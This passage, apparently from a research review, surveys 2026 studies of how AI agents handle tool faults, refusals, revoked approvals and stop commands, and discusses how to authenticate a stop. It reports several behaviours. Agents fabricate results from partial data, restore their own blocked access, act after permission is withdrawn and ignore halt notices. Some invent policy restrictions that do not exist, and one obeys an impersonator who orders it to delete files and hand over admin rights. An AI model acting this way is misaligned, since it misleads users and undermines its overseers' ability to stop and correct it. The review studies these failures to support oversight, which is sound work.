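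Overseers can also use a simple program to read the status line. More than 99% of the answers marked FAILED were honest, while nearly half of those that omitted the line contained fabrications. Because every tool call in the benchmark failed, these figures don't show how often the line would lead a model to reject a good result. Most of the benchmark's silent failures also left visible signs, such as a missing field or garbled text, so the line may be less useful when a tool returns a believable wrong number.

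The main experiment used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. A larger model from the same family judged its answers, and one person checked a sample of 30 judgments. In more limited tests, three other models also invented more when the prompt told them to rely on the tool, and the smaller ones had higher rates of invention overall.

### Partial data and refused access

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports 2,100 runs with planned faults, in which four agents attempted 30 tasks using real files, small databases and a local web server. Each task had an alternative route to the answer. The agents used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

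| Fault | Correct answer | Fabricated answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine fault types | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

In one run with partial data, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000. The correct figure was $48,750.

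Different faults affected different tools, so Kaynar and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison. They broke the same call each time and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after an explicit refusal. Most of the difference therefore comes from giving the agent misleading data. An overseer who hides a block by returning an empty result may get fewer false reports than one who returns plausible data.

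Kaynar and colleagues graded answers against known correct ones. Two AI judges agreed on 94% of these grades but only 67% of their classifications of the agents' behaviour, so the grades are more reliable than the classifications. The 78.1% "honest failure" figure includes runs that ended without any answer, so it isn't the share of agents that clearly reported the refusal.

Telling agents never to invent data reduced fabrication overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%, but not when agents received only part of the data. A stronger model that monitored the agents and checked their final answers reduced the overall rate further, to 10.8%. The rate was still 32.1% when agents received partial data, because a total computed from half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received. An overseer needs a separate copy of the data to catch that error.

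### Faults, refusals and withdrawn permission

As with the warehouse robot, an agent should try to recover from a fault but comply with an authorised stop. A generic error doesn't distinguish between them, so the agent may try to recover in both cases.

In the permission-denied runs, Kaynar and colleagues made a file unreadable and normally prevented the agent from changing the file's permissions. When they removed that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because the agent could restore its own access. This counted as a successful repair, but if an overseer had locked the file to stop the agent, the same repair would have undone the stop.

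*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can mostly tell a stated refusal from a technical fault, but not reliably.

Agents also make the opposite mistake. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) examines agents that receive an empty result from a broken tool and blame a privacy or policy restriction that doesn't exist. Sethi and colleagues found this in no more than about 1.7% of answers in their tests. Even so, an invented restriction can hide a fault that needs repair, and it makes an agent's reports of real blocks less credible.

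The wording of a stop message affects how agents interpret it. In tests without a signature check, Biyani and colleagues compared several messages that all told the agent to terminate immediately. When the message said that a human overseer had ordered the halt, agents failed to comply in 0.9% of software-repair tests and 3.1% of command-line tests. When it said that the agent had used 95% of its computing budget, the figures were 20.6% and 31.1%. Some models read the budget message as a deadline. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) likewise reports that the wording of a search tool's refusal affects whether agents refrain from answering.

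*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) comes closest to comparing announced and unannounced interruptions. Five models worked on tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, could change before they acted. The prompt stated the authorization rule. Without notice that the approval or fact had changed, all five mostly went ahead and made unauthorized changes, even when they could have looked up the current status. A timely notice prevented nearly all such changes by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, and fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

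The study shows that an overseer who silently withdraws permission, but leaves the agent able to act, loses most of the compliance that a notice would have produced. The uninformed agents may have assumed that their permission was still valid, so their noncompliance wasn't necessarily resistance, and the study doesn't settle whether noticing a stop leads to resistance.

Enforcing approvals worked even without notifying the agents. In a coding task, three of the models tried to publish software after their approval had been revoked. A service that didn't check approvals accepted all twelve attempts, and one that did check them refused all twelve. After eleven of those refusals, the agents published instead to a test site, which their instructions named as the fallback and which they had separate permission to use.

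### What explaining a refusal does to ordinary work

Some designers withhold the reason for a block so that an agent can't probe the rules. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how much legitimate work is lost as a result. Their software checks each tool call against a written policy and blocks any that violate it. The agent received either a bare refusal, which said only that the call had not gone through, or an explained refusal, which named the broken rule and added advice, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

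Five Qwen models each attempted 278 customer-service tasks under each condition:

| | No checks | Bare refusals | Explained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | None | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | Not applicable | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Explaining refusals recovered about half of the work lost to blocking, but the difference between bare and explained refusals was small enough that it could be due to chance (p = 0.13). There is stronger evidence that agents given explanations more often met the missing requirement and then carried out the action properly (p = 0.02). These agents also made fewer blocked calls, mainly because they repeated the same forbidden call less often.

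Task completion rose in four of the five models and fell in the largest, from 75.9% to 71.2%. The explanations can't have caused most of that fall. Of the 43 tasks that the largest model completed only in the bare-refusal condition, 35 involved no refusal in the explained condition, so the model saw no explanation in them.

Explanations didn't clearly encourage rule-breaking either. An AI judge found policy violations in 5.6% of tasks with bare refusals and 6.5% with explained ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This is somewhat reassuring about probing, but only for agents doing ordinary customer service. Sankar and colleagues used only explained refusals when they tested attacks on the agents, so they couldn't measure whether the explanations helped an attacker.

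Many of these refusals ended once the agent met a condition, such as obtaining the customer's consent. A stop often has no condition the agent can meet, and an overseer's explanation should say this, what the agent may still do, and whom it should ask. Otherwise the agent may treat the stop as one more requirement to satisfy.

### Obeying the wrong person

An agent that complies with announced stops may also comply with false ones. Perez's earlier example comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent obeyed a stranger's commands to shut down, delete its files and hand over administrator rights. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead a group of test agents that had their own computers, email addresses and accounts on the chat service Discord.

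The stranger was one of these researchers, and the trick failed at first. In their existing channel, the agent checked the researcher's permanent user ID and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted the owner's name as proof of identity.

In another case, the same agent published a researcher's name without permission. The researcher, who had no right to order the agent to stop, kept rejecting its apologies until it agreed to leave the server. The agent announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it answered whenever somebody new addressed it, because it had no way to halt itself. Its owner reversed the decision to leave by sending one message.

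Where a notice appears can also affect whether an agent mentions it. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent halt notices to agents that were checking a server. When the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, two older OpenAI models didn't mention it in any of 20 runs. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they mentioned it in all 20 runs. They didn't stop in any of the 40 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, stopped in 80% of its runs.

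Training agents to obey every halt notice they find would make them easier to fool with fake stops like those Biyani and colleagues planted in files. Munirathinam also tested a separate program that ended the agent's run whenever it saw the notice, which worked in all 120 trials. But a program that recognizes only the text of a notice would also act on a forged copy.

### What authenticating a stop requires

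Biyani and colleagues, for example, used a signature check. The operator's software signs requests with a private key, and others can check them with the matching public key. The agent's instructions include a short fingerprint of the public key before any stop arrives. The signed record contains the full text of the request, the task it applies to and the time it was issued. A program outside the agent's working environment checks the record and reports the result.

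Including the task and time in a signed stop message helps prevent an intruder from copying yesterday's genuine stop and sending it again today. Keeping the check outside the model also matters, because an agent can write "verified" without having verified anything. In the two sets of benchmark tests, every completed check confirmed the signature, so the experiment doesn't show what agents do when a signature is false.

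A valid signature shows which key signed a request, but not whether the key's holder was entitled to stop that agent. Perez separates the question of who may stop what from the technical means of stopping. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, because the danger is usually obvious and a delay can kill. But someone can also press it for no reason, and the sudden halt can injure riders.

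A warehouse could let anyone in the aisle pause the robot, but allow only a supervisor to cancel its order and only an administrator to erase its memory or transfer control. The impersonator in Shapira and colleagues' study did much more harm with the deletion and the transfer than with the shutdown request.

Restarting should require stronger proof than pausing, since a forged release would undo a real stop. The proof must still be valid when the robot moves. Santos-Grueiro's system checks an approval when an action takes effect, and the robot could do the same. If one supervisor signs a release at 14:05 and another orders a new stop at 14:06, the robot should stay where it is.

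### How far tool failures can stand in for interruptions

Tool failures most resemble an interruption when the overseer stops an agent by removing a tool or cancelling its password. The agent keeps running and sees a call fail, so the studies give a reasonable indication of how announcing such a block would affect the agent's reports.

These tests are a poor guide to whether an agent would comply when its overseer interrupts it. Kraishan told the agents to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, and Kaynar and colleagues counted a successful workaround as a correct result. After an authorised stop, an agent that persisted in the same way could be disobeying its overseer.

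Silent faults also differ from hidden overrides in what they change. In Kraishan's trials, the tool carried out the action correctly and then returned a false value. If an overseer secretly blocks a payment and reports success, the message looks normal, and the agent might not notice the missing payment until it checks the account later. The 58.8% detection rate therefore can't be applied directly to hidden overrides.

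None of the three fault-injection studies tested how an agent accounts for the gap when it resumes after a complete stop.

These studies also used mostly small or older models, so the rates may not hold for the strongest agents of late 2026. More capable agents may make fewer false reports but still make some. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 5.5% of all faulted runs, but in 27.2% of those with partial data.
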